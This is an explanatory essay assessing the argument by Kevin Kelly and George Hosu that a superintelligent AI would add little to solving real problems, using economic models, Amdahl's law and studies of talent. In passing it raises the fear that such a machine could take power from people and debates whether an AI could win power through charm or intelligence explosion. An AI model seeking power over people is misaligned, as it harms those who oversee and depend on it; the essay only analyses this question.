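# Would an intelligence far above human level be much better at solving real problems? The argument that strong AI is irrelevant

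## The argument that strong AI would be irrelevant

Several companies are trying to build machines that would reason better than any person. If one succeeds, some people expect cures for most diseases within a few years, while others fear that such a machine could take power away from people or destroy humanity. Both groups assume that a mind far cleverer than any human's would also be far better at getting things done in the world.

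A smaller group of writers rejects the assumption. They think human brains already supply most of the thinking the world can use, and that a shortage of experiments, data, materials and cooperation holds progress back. A superhuman machine would have to wait for these too. The best-known statement of this view is *Thinkism* (2008), by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. George Hosu, a programmer who builds machine-learning tools and posts as George3d6, took it further in two essays, published in 2019 and 2021. If they are right, there is less reason both to hope for advanced AI and to fear it.

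### Terms

General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and plan across many kinds of problem, whether or not those who have it achieve their goals. Some writers include success in reaching goals in the definition, which would settle in advance part of what Kelly and Hosu dispute. Strong AI is a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Philosophers also use the phrase for the separate claim that such a machine would have a mind.

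Superintelligence is general intelligence far above that of the best humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thinking takes about nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of a great many minds, each perhaps no better than a person's, that work together so well that they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than chimpanzees. An objection to one of these forms may not apply to the other two.

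Kelly later argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but nobody thinks either is smarter than a person. He also expects design trade-offs to prevent any one machine from doing everything better than people do. Much of this may be right, but the argument that superintelligence would be irrelevant doesn't depend on it. A machine that out-thinks the best specialists in one field after another would count as superintelligent even without a single scale, and in *Thinkism* Kelly grants that such a machine might exist and asks what it could do.

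A "real problem" is one whose solution changes what people can do or what happens to them. Examples include curing a cancer, building a fusion reactor, forecasting a war and finding a flaw in the software that runs a bank. A chess endgame doesn't count. Hosu sets chess and Go aside as small and pointless exceptions to his view. The list includes the software flaw because excluding every problem that can be solved by thinking would make the argument true by definition.

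### Experiments take calendar time

In *Thinkism*, posted on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008, Kelly argued against people who expected a "Singularity", a point at which self-improving machines would solve all the remaining technical problems in quick succession. He imagined someone recognising a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's ninety-seventh birthday. Believers in the Singularity expected that such an AI would absorb the internet's idle computing power within hours, work out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more, and email orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier would deliver proteins that, once mixed, would assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after the AI arrived.

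Kelly thought this scenario confuses intelligence with work. He found the confusion in an essay by its believers, which said that even humans could probably solve the outstanding difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. He called the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it well enough "thinkism", and used cancer and ageing as counterexamples. Nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading and contemplating every published paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary facts. Someone has to run experiments to find them, and experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

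Kelly anticipated the suggestion that researchers could avoid the delay by experimenting on a simulated cell. He answered that somebody must still check the simulation against a real cell, which takes as long as the cell's own processes do. In 2017 he added that a model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Simulations can therefore save time by weeding out unpromising ideas early, but a final test on the real thing is still necessary.

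Kelly's argument shows that some waiting is unavoidable in any science that studies slow things. But he gives no figures for how much of a typical project consists of such waiting, or for how many of today's experiments a better thinker could skip.

### Brains for hire, and people who hold the keys

*Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, Hosu's first essay, which George3d6 posted on 23 October 2019, opens with an economic argument framed as a joke. The world already has about 7.7 billion general intelligences in the form of humans, Hosu wrote, and anyone can hire most of them for less than two dollars an hour. They learn new skills and teach each other. Yet nobody complains of a severe shortage of humans, and few people think that 70 billion of us would do much better than 7 billion. If mental labour were scarce, its price would soar, and hundreds of millions of people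 with good brains would not be looking for work.

He expected the reply that quality matters more than numbers, and that a few dozen copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve what millions of average people could not. He answered that near the top of the range, higher intelligence scores no longer go with greater achievement. Great scientists and engineers nearly all have high IQs, but in his judgement the people with the very highest scores have mostly done little notable work. He thought any test of machine intelligence would have the same problem, because engineers who selected machines for high scores might get machines that were good at the test but not at solving real problems.

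A highly intelligent machine would also have to prove its ability. Its makers could test it on old data, but those cover only treatments and designs that people have already tried. They could also test it in simulation, but biology takes far too much computation to model well. Otherwise they would need laboratories and money, and the people who control those would want proof first. Intelligence also would not make up for missing tools. Max Planck, born into a Neolithic tribe, might have become just a particularly clever hunter, and Bronze Age smiths did without steel because they lacked hot enough furnaces and trade in the right ores.

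In the second essay, two years later, Hosu turned from the supply of intelligent people to the obstacles that limit what they can do. One obstacle was the wait for materials and money. A perfect intelligence might do all the analysis for a physics laboratory and run its supply chain, but the next advance could still depend on a shipment of niobium due in four days and a grant due next month. The other was entrenched power. A king with ten sons may well choose the ablest as his heir, but more than a million of his hundred million subjects are abler still, and none of them is considered. Similarly, a machine that traded 20% better than anyone on Wall Street would achieve little against a trader whose bank had inside information, influence over the regulators and billions to stake. Hosu doubted that the machine could gain such a position through charm. He argued that people understand each other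 because they are alike, so one brain can model another accurately with little effort, and a computer might never run so good a model with a practical amount of resources.

In this essay he used "intelligence" in a narrower sense, to mean conceptual thinking that can be put into words, code or mathematics. This makes it easier to conclude that intelligence has little to do with power, because skills such as sensing a group's mood and winning people's trust no longer count as intelligence.

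Kelly and Hosu also agree that so many people think otherwise because those who enjoy thinking overrate it. The essayist Venkatesh Rao (2021) made the same charge against clever people in general in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*. The charge may be fair to some of them, but it is about their motives, and a belief that flatters its holder can still be correct.

### Five premises and a conclusion

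Neither man sets his case out step by step. Collected from the essays and put in order, it runs as follows.

1. General intelligence is already plentiful in human brains, and more of it adds little.
2. Beyond some level, being cleverer makes a mind little more effective.
3. Progress waits on experiments, data and tools, which thought cannot replace or much hasten.
4. On many problems people already perform near the limit that any mind could reach.
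5. Power over people and resources does not come from intelligence.

Conclusion: a superintelligence would add little to the solving of real problems.

"The irrelevance argument" refers here to the whole argument. Premise 1 and most of premise 2 come from Hosu's first essay, and premise 5 comes from his second. Premise 3 is Kelly's, and Hosu repeats it in both essays. The nearest thing to a source for premise 4 is a question Kelly asked in 2017 of people who assume that the maximum possible intelligence is far above the human level: "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

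That question mixes two separate ideas, which are covered by premises 2 and 4. Premise 2 is that making a mind more intelligent eventually stops helping. Premise 4 concerns a task's headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best that any mind could achieve. Some tasks have no headroom. Nobody can call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time in the long run, so a superintelligence would do no better at it than a child. Premise 4 is that many serious problems have less headroom than we tend to suppose.

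Refuting one of the five premises would not refute the rest. According to premises 1 and 2, thinking is not scarce, because the world has plenty of ordinary thinking and better thinking is worth little more. The other three premises are about what sets the limit instead: experiments and tools in science (premise 3), obtainable information in prediction (premise 4), and position and trust in society (premise 5). Proof that a handful of exceptional scientists had been responsible for most discoveries would weaken premise 2 but not premise 3, since cell cultures would still take weeks to grow.

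The two groups are connected in one way, which weakens premise 1. Economists call two inputs complements when each is of little use without the other, and they call the input whose shortage sets a project's pace its bottleneck. A field that is waiting for a collider has little for extra physicists to do. An observer would see able people doing little, which is what Hosu sees in the labour market. These people may be idle because something else is scarce, so their idleness does not show that thinking would be worth little where nothing else was scarce.

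Premises 3, 4 and 5 also each apply to only some problems. The slowness of cells doesn't affect a mathematical proof, and the favouritism of kings doesn't affect whether a new alloy holds. To reach a conclusion about real problems in general, a defender needs to show that in nearly every important field, at least one premise holds, while an opponent needs to find one important field where none does.

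The premises do not apply equally to Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Premise 1 is an objection to collective superintelligence, and premise 2 is an objection to quality superintelligence. Kelly's point about calendar time applies mainly to speed superintelligence, since thinking faster helps least when events in the world are slow. A mind of higher quality might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Kelly partly admits this when he predicts that a super AI would ask questions no human would ask.

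### Almost no advantage, or no sudden transformation

Kelly and Hosu conclude that a superintelligence would add little, but they switch between a strong and a weak version of this conclusion. The strong version is that it would have almost no advantage over people on real problems. The weak version is that it would have a real advantage, perhaps a large one, but would bring no sudden transformation.

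In *Thinkism*, Kelly relies on the strong conclusion when he describes physicists who learn nothing, says that no amount of thought will explain the cell, and assures readers that they can relax. But in the same essay he has "no doubt" that a super AI can speed up science, and he writes that the rate of discovery "will hopefully be significantly accelerated". By 2017 he was more confident, writing that the rate would "certainly" rise significantly and that AI below the superhuman level would "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century. Some of his strongest claims also include a time limit. He writes that no super AI could think about past nuclear experiments and produce working fusion "in a day", which hardly anybody would dispute and which does not rule out producing it in five years. *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, promised reasons to expect that superintelligence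 would be a fairly big deal, and a reader who had seen only Kelly's concessions might not see how the two sides disagreed.

Hosu's claims vary more in strength. The first essay has "useless" in its title, and near the end of the second he remains unconvinced that intelligence is of great use for anything except board games and essays like his own. In between, he says a superintelligence would "most certainly" help people build better tools, and he suspects that more intelligent agents would speed science up somewhat, without the gains compounding. When readers of the first essay pressed him, he gave the weak conclusion, describing the dispute as one over how much progress AI would bring. He said it might bring a certain amount, which would already be significant, while its enthusiasts expected a hundred million times as much. He also says he holds his views with very little confidence.

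Hosu's argument has a further difficulty, because he expects tremendous progress from ordinary machine learning. Slow experiments, scarce materials and stingy owners hold back specialised programs too, and if these obstacles do not cancel the benefits of a specialised program, they cannot be enough to cancel those of a general one. Hosu answers that a specialised tool does what people cannot, whereas a general intelligence would only duplicate people who are cheap to hire. This repeats premise 1, which covers a machine at human level. For a machine much better than people, he also needs premise 2.

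Kelly's advice to relax is justified only if the premises support the strong conclusion. If a machine took ten years to remake medicine or warfare, rather than the predicted ten days, people would still have reason to worry.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts many of the same obstacles and places himself between the two extremes. The machine in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory work, and it runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Bostrom's terms, that is a large gain in speed and number and a modest gain in quality. Amodei denies that it would transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He finds it "equally implausible"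 that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, though he does not call this view crazy. He notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern, but he doubts that either fully holds it.

Amodei thinks people should ask about intelligence what economists ask about labour or capital, which is how much one more unit adds. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. The returns to intelligence on a task are how much more gets done when the thinking improves and all else stays fixed. Amodei expects these returns to vary from task to task and to grow over time as intelligent minds find ways round the obstacles. Kelly would recognise most of the limiting factors Amodei lists, which are the pace of the outside world, missing data, unpredictability, human rules and physical law. Amodei also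 applies the point to AI itself. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other factors will come to limit what the extra intelligence can do.

He guesses that such machines would fit the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and he is very sceptical that anything could fit a century into a single year. He acknowledges that these figures are guesses, and his company builds such systems. In a later essay on risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says he begins to worry about civilisation when AI reaches this same level. His forecast is still compatible with the weak conclusion, read literally, because none of the progress he predicts happens overnight. A machine that sped research up by a tenth would also be compatible with it, so accepting the weak conclusion doesn't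 settle which of these machines to expect.

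## Would more minds, or cleverer minds, add much?

Premise 1 is about adding more minds like ours, and premise 2 is about adding cleverer ones. We have some historical evidence on each, because the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1900 and some people have always been much cleverer than others.

### More physicists, slower physics

Hosu compares 70 billion people with 7 billion, assuming that the benefit of extra brains does not grow in proportion to their number, and then asks why artificial brains should help. Few economists would expect ten times as many people to achieve ten times as much, but that doesn't establish premise 1, which requires the additional 63 billion to achieve next to nothing.

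His evidence for the stronger claim is the history of physics. He estimates that the theorists of the early twentieth century came from a pool of a few hundred thousand fairly rich European and American men, and that the pool is now about ten thousand times larger because almost anyone with the aptitude can enter the field. Even after generous deductions for bad schooling and discrimination, he arrives at a hundredfold increase, and he puts the number of working scientists at hundreds of times what it was. A physicist in 1950 who foresaw this growth might have expected a revolution, but Hosu thinks physics has been fairly stagnant for seventy years, with some relief from large and expensive experiments. He argues that a hundred thousand thinkers have not produced anything a hundred times better than general relativity, which took only a hundred.

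General relativity is a poor benchmark because it can only be discovered once. Physics may also have slowed for lack of data, which has little to do with the value of thinking. Amodei, who expects far more from extra intelligence than Hosu does, says theorists in particle physics have plenty of ideas but too little accelerator data to choose between them. If a lack of data caused the slowdown, it is evidence for premise 3.

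Computer chips make a better test, because their progress is easy to measure. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate hardly changed, research productivity, which the paper defines as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The paper also finds rising effort and falling productivity in other industries, products and firms. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that found the same result outside the United States.

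Whether ideas have become "harder" to find depends on how one counts progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions the choice to count it in percentages. Twenty doublings, which take forty years, multiply the transistors on a chip by about a million. A doubling at the end of that period adds about a million times as many transistors as one at the start, but takes only 18 times as many researchers. If progress is counted in transistors, each researcher has become far more productive. Neither way of counting suggests that the extra researchers were useless.

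### What ten times the researchers would buy

Economists usually describe the production of knowledge with a formula like this one:

growth rate of knowledge = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the stock of knowledge, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help less than proportionally, for instance because two teams make the same discovery. If λ is 0, they add nothing. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

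If λ is 0.5, for example, ten times as many researchers initially make progress about 3.2 times (10^0.5) as fast. The growth rate falls again as the easier discoveries run out, but the larger workforce keeps its advantage, because at any given level of knowledge it faces the same difficulty as the smaller one and moves 3.2 times as fast. If neither workforce changes size, the larger one reaches every later level in less than a third of the time, whatever the value of β. Discoveries that would have taken a century take about 32 years.

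That is a strongly diminishing return, since going ten times as fast would take a hundred times as many researchers, but it is still far from premise 1. λ would have to be about 0.04 for ten times as many researchers to speed things up by only a tenth.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how fast chips would have improved without the extra researchers. A workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s, facing the problems its successors faced, would need about 36 years for each doubling if λ is 1, and eight or nine if λ is 0.5. In either case, the extra researchers sped up progress a great deal, even though each achieved less than an earlier researcher had.

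A defender of premise 1 could object that the argument from these numbers is circular. A constant growth rate and a growing workforce would also fit a world in which ideas are as easy to find as ever and the extra researchers contribute nothing, so Bloom and colleagues' figures alone can't rule out a λ of zero. But chip makers compete fiercely on price and performance. If the extra researchers had contributed nothing, any company could have dismissed seventeen of every eighteen and kept up with its rivals at a fraction of the cost. It is hard to believe that companies missed this for forty years.

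### How machines would differ from extra people

The formula treats all researchers as alike. Machines might differ from additional people in speed, price and coordination, all of which readers raised in reply to Hosu's first essay.

Speed helps because one researcher with ten years to work can build each idea on the last, which ten researchers with one year each can't do nearly as well. λ is below 1 partly because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. A workforce whose members all thought ten times faster would do ten years of thinking in a year without adding to this duplication. But it would spend much of that year waiting for experiments, so speed would help most in work that needs few of them.

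Hosu compares the cost of a machine with that of a person who will work for less than two dollars an hour. That is roughly what an untrained worker costs in a poor country. A research chemist costs far more, partly because it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate one. Once a program has learned chemistry, its owners can copy it, and each copy starts work as a trained chemist. Hosu doubts that the computing would be cheap enough to make this worthwhile. He may be right about some machines, but premise 1 is supposed to hold even if the machines are cheap.

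Copies of one program could work together better or worse than people do. People in a large company put much of their effort into their own careers and into keeping one another informed. Copies might have less reason to compete and could pass on everything they learned. But they might also think too much alike. If a thousand copies of one physicist all had the same good idea and all overlooked the same mistake, λ would be lower for them than for a thousand different people.

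In his second essay, Hosu makes another argument, based on the labour market. The best programmers and mathematicians mostly work for technology companies, in businesses such as advertising and logistics. Companies that make their money from scientific research spend most of their hiring budgets on laboratory workers, salespeople and marketing. He infers that brainpower is less useful in science than in advertising. But pay depends on how much money a worker brings in for the employer. An advertising company keeps most of the profit from a better algorithm, whereas a scientist who discovers a law of nature earns nothing from most of its uses. Universities can also pay less because so many clever people want to be professors anyway. High salaries in advertising are therefore weak evidence of what another good scientist would be worth to society.

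### Do the cleverest people achieve more?

To support premise 2, Hosu cites the people with the most famous IQs (Marilyn vos Savant, Chris Langan, Terence Tao, William James Sidis and Kim Ung-yong) and calls their achievements "rather unimpressive". Tao is a strange choice, because he won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006. The others are a biased sample. People with very high scores who do important work become famous for the work, so those who are famous mainly for their scores tend to have done less.

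A fairer test is to identify able people while they are young and see what they go on to do. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, did this with the 4,710 teenagers who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants try to solve six hard problems worth 42 points in total, and this group averaged 16. The economists then looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics and what each contestant had published by 2015.

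The Olympiad contestants were all exceptional, since their countries had selected them, but their scores still predicted what they went on to do. Each additional point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A ten-point gap therefore corresponds to roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictors. Among people with mathematics doctorates, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten top-ranked programmes, though that figure is rough because only about ten of the 4,710 contestants won one. In a summary of the research, Agarwal and Gaule give the example of Grigori Perelman, who had a perfect Olympiad score in 1982 and later proved the Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for about a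 century.

The pattern has other possible explanations. A high score reflects practice as well as ability, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on which matters more. Teenagers who do well may also like mathematics most and so stay in it. The study doesn't count what those who left mathematics achieved as engineers or bankers. Mathematicians also need little except time to think, so differences in ability could matter more to them than to people who run slow experiments.

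The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers a wider range of careers. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 by giving children under 13 the SAT, a test for university applicants. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, who took over the project, have followed thousands of the high scorers into middle age. Among children in the top 1% for mathematical ability, the top quarter went on to earn more doctorates, publish more scientific papers and hold more patents than the bottom quarter. Higher scorers also had more papers and patents among people with the same level of degree. Few people became famous, even among the very top scorers, so Hosu is right that a high score guarantees nothing. But these results are evidence against the idea that extra ability stops helping once a person is clever enough.

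Hosu describes IQ as a filter that nearly all great scientists pass, but that predicts little among those who do. The first claim is plausible, since Agarwal and Gaule mention a reported average IQ of about 140 among physicists with doctorates, a level that only around one person in 250 reaches. The Olympiad and SAT scores both count against the second claim. The filter also weakens premise 1. If only about 30 million of the world's 7.7 billion people match the average physicist on this measure, the kind of thinking that physics needs is much scarcer than Hosu's head count implies.

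His other argument for premise 2 is that a measure stops being useful when people try to maximise it. Part of this is ordinary statistics. If the correlation between test scores and achievement is 0.5, someone four standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average on the test can expect to be two above average in achievement. Expected achievement still goes up with every extra point, but the top scorer will rarely be the top achiever, because many more people have slightly lower scores and some of them will be luckier or more determined.

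Hosu's more serious worry is that years of selecting machines for their scores would completely break the correlation between scores and useful work. One reader of the essay objected that the same reasoning would also lead to false conclusions elsewhere. A vehicle's speed is only a proxy for how long it takes to cross the Atlantic, since stops and loading take time too, but it would have been foolish, just before the aeroplane, to predict that faster vehicles would not shorten the trip. Developers can also replace a test when its scores stop tracking useful work, and their customers will complain if they don't. Hosu's worry is a good reason to expect that some machines with excellent scores will disappoint, but it does not show that a machine that really was better at thinking would achieve little.

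### Multiple discovery

Hosu also thinks that no individual mind matters very much. Without Planck, he writes, someone else would probably have worked out quantum mechanics, perhaps a few years later. There is a lot of evidence for this view. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, somebody usually makes the discovery.

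Amodei draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that most of these discoveries are new ways to measure living things or intervene in them. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. He also notes that many of the projects were cheap and unpromising at the start, and that some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

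But talent is only part of why some scientists succeed repeatedly. One great discovery makes it easier to get money, equipment and good students for the next. Amodei's CRISPR example is also less clear-cut than he suggests. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but didn't show by experiment that they belong to an immune system until 2007. Turning that system into a tool took five more years and further laboratory work, and two groups managed it at almost the same time. Better thinking might have shortened the wait, but probably by much less than 25 years.

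The sociologist Robert Merton suggested in 1961 that both observations could be true because other scientists could make each of a great scientist's discoveries, but it would take many of them to make them all. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with 30 other scientists in all. Science could have had any one of those discoveries without Kelvin, but it would have needed thirty people to replace him.

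Small delays can add up, too. If Planck brought quantum theory forward by three years, his absence would have made little difference by now. But suppose ten discoveries each depend on the one before, and a better thinker takes three years less than people would to make each one. The last then comes thirty years early. Multiple discovery shows that people would make these discoveries eventually, but a cleverer mind could still make the later ones decades sooner.

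### Beyond the human range

The evidence so far comes from differences between people, but a superintelligence would be outside that range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of such machines, thinks those differences are a misleading guide. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that the word "intelligence" evokes a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of only 120. He prefers to compare species, and argues that social skill and business sense come from the brain as much as algebra does, and that chimpanzees don't run companies. In his view, the gap between a village idiot and Einstein would be a small dot on a scale from amoeba to human.

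When a reader put this comparison to Hosu, he replied that bears do well because they are strong, eat almost anything and can go without food for a long time, but that a bear three times the size wouldn't necessarily do better. He argued that if a better version of a trait hasn't evolved, the trait is probably already at its best. He added that cockroaches will outlive us and are doing very well by their own standards.

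This is a reasonable point about evolution, but evolution favors a trait when its benefits to an animal outweigh its drawbacks. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A computer in a warehouse has neither problem. Survival is also the wrong test here, because cockroaches may well outlast people without being able to solve problems like curing cancer.

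François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a stronger objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. In his summary of the essay, which the entrepreneur Florent Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence. He describes a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and says this system has been improving itself for a long time. He argues that most human intelligence is in our civilisation, and that our environment, not our brains, currently limits us.

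*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things like tools. Hosu argues from history. Brains have hardly changed since Aristotle, and if they were what mattered, the industrial revolution should have started in Athens or Rome.

Chollet supported his case with a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem. No method of searching for solutions does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this is trivial, because it concerns problems picked at random. Real problems have patterns, which is why learning works and why a human brain does better than random guessing. The theorem doesn't rule out one mind being better than another at nearly everything people care about.

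Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He added that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to someone from 1517.

His two comparisons support different conclusions. People in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017, so the magic came from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet says. The chimpanzee is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because psychologists have tried giving apes a human upbringing. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home, much like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have the wrong kind of throat for speech,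 and later apes learned a hundred or more signs, but none of them went on to learn arithmetic from a schoolbook. They were surrounded by human culture but could take in very little of it.

Brains and culture therefore look like complements, which is why Chollet and Hosu can be right about history and still be wrong about machines. Brains stayed the same while culture grew, so better brains can't explain why life in 2017 differed from life in 1517. But better brains might still have made a difference. Human muscles haven't grown stronger since Aristotle's day either, and stronger workers can't explain the growth of industry, but engines far stronger than any worker changed almost everything about it.

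We can't infer from the comparison with apes how much a mind above the human level would gain. Language may have been a threshold, because a species that can put what it learns into words can build up knowledge over generations instead of starting again each time. If there is no comparable threshold higher up, the gap between a superintelligence and us might be more like the gap between a great mathematician and a good one than the gap between a human and an ape. That would be much smaller than Yudkowsky expects but, judging by the Olympiad contestants, still too large for premise 2 to hold.

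## Bottlenecks: how far better thinking can speed up a project

Premise 3 is that thinking can't replace experiments, data and tools, or speed them up much. Hardly anyone thinks it could replace all of them, so the disagreement is about how much it could speed them up. Kelly and Hosu give no figure, but a rule from computer engineering provides a way to estimate one.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some steps of a program have to wait for others. A reader of Hosu's second essay made the same argument about thinking. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and that it becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Then

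speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the time that everything else takes, and p/s is the time that thinking now takes, both as shares of the original total. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p). If thinking takes half the original time, even instant thought can only double the project's speed. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which makes the project 1.82 times as fast. A hundredfold increase makes it 1.98 times as fast.

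A laboratory that spends a tenth of its time thinking would work only 11% faster if the thinking were instant. Hosu's guess that more intelligent agents would speed science up "somewhat" would be about right if most laboratories were like this one.

The reader who raised the law also gave the usual reply, that people may overestimate how much of a project requires something other than thinking because they underestimate what really effective thinking can do. The law can't settle whether they do, because p is based on how people work now. Using that value assumes that a better thinker would run the same number and kind of experiments, one after another.

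### Faster thought or fewer experiments

A hypothetical team is developing a new material. It makes a batch, tests it, and works out what to try next. Each round takes eight weeks of experiment and four weeks of thought. The team needs 20 rounds, so the project takes 240 weeks, or more than four and a half years. The table gives the total time if thought becomes instant, if the team needs fewer rounds, and if both happen.

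| Rounds needed | Four weeks of thought per round | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 weeks | 160 weeks |
| 10 | 120 weeks | 80 weeks |
| 5 | 60 weeks | 40 weeks |

Instant thought alone makes the project 1.5 times as fast, which is the maximum under Amdahl's law when thinking takes a third of the time. If the thinker also chooses experiments well enough to need only ten rounds, the project goes three times as fast, and with five rounds it goes six times as fast, even though each experiment takes as long as before. A mind that thought at human speed but needed only five rounds would finish in 60 weeks, while an instant thinker who needed all 20 would take 160. In Bostrom's terms, a quality superintelligence could finish this project well before a speed superintelligence.

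The number of rounds that better thinking saves depends on why the team needed 20. Perhaps it changed two ingredients at once and couldn't tell which one mattered, or spent a year on a theory that its early results counted against. A better thinker could have avoided those rounds. But sometimes nobody could have predicted a result, and the team had to run the test. Amodei expects AI to learn more from a first round of experiments, so that it can focus the second on the key questions. He also thinks each project needs some "irreducible" number of rounds to find out what nobody can deduce.

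A simple search has such a minimum. Suppose the material hardens only above a certain temperature, the furnace has 1,024 settings, and each test shows only whether one setting is hot enough. The best plan is to test the middle setting, discard half the range, and repeat, which finds the lowest setting that works in ten rounds. Without other information about the answer, no mind could be sure of finding it in fewer rounds with one furnace. A team with 31 furnaces needs only two rounds, because 31 evenly spaced tests narrow the range to 32 settings and 31 more tests identify the right one. This cuts the time from 80 weeks to 16 but raises the number of tests from ten to 62.

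Being able to work in parallel matters even more for a whole field than for one project. Each project takes some minimum time, but a field with enough laboratories can run any number of projects at once. Amodei thinks that many of the big discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so different groups could pursue them at the same time. So although he doubts that AI would fit a century of progress into one year, he is open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea that it could fit a thousand years into five or ten.

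Computer scientists learned something similar about Amdahl's law. The law is correct for a job of fixed size, but John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer usually give it bigger problems. With 1,024 processors, he and his colleagues achieved speed-ups of more than a thousand on problems they had enlarged to suit the machine.

In *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, Hosu doubts that a superhuman machine would be much use, partly because the biggest bottleneck may be time and resources rather than intelligence. But in the example project, where experiments are the biggest bottleneck and take two-thirds of the time, better thinking could still make the work six times as fast by reducing the number of experiments the team needs.

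Overcoming a limitation doesn't necessarily help greatly, so one reader's reply to that essay doesn't follow either. The reader argued that overcoming the limits of intelligence would help greatly because intelligence is still a limitation, even if it isn't the biggest. If the team thought for only one day in each round, and really did need all 20 rounds, instant thought would save it less than 2% of its time.

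### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. Most pairs of inputs are somewhere between complements and substitutes, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, researchers will use about σ% more thinking per experiment.

The standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

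Y = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, T is the amount of thought and E is the amount of experiment. Suppose T and E both start at 1, so Y is also 1, and thought then increases a hundredfold while experiment stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, output rises to about 1.98, and no further amount of thought could bring it to 2. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30. In general, when only thought increases, output has a ceiling if σ is below 1 but not if it is 1 or more.

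Amdahl's law also gave 1.98 for a project that was half thinking, because the two formulas are the same when σ is 0.5 and T and E are the speeds of thinking and of everything else. Amdahl's law is therefore a fairly pessimistic case of the general formula.

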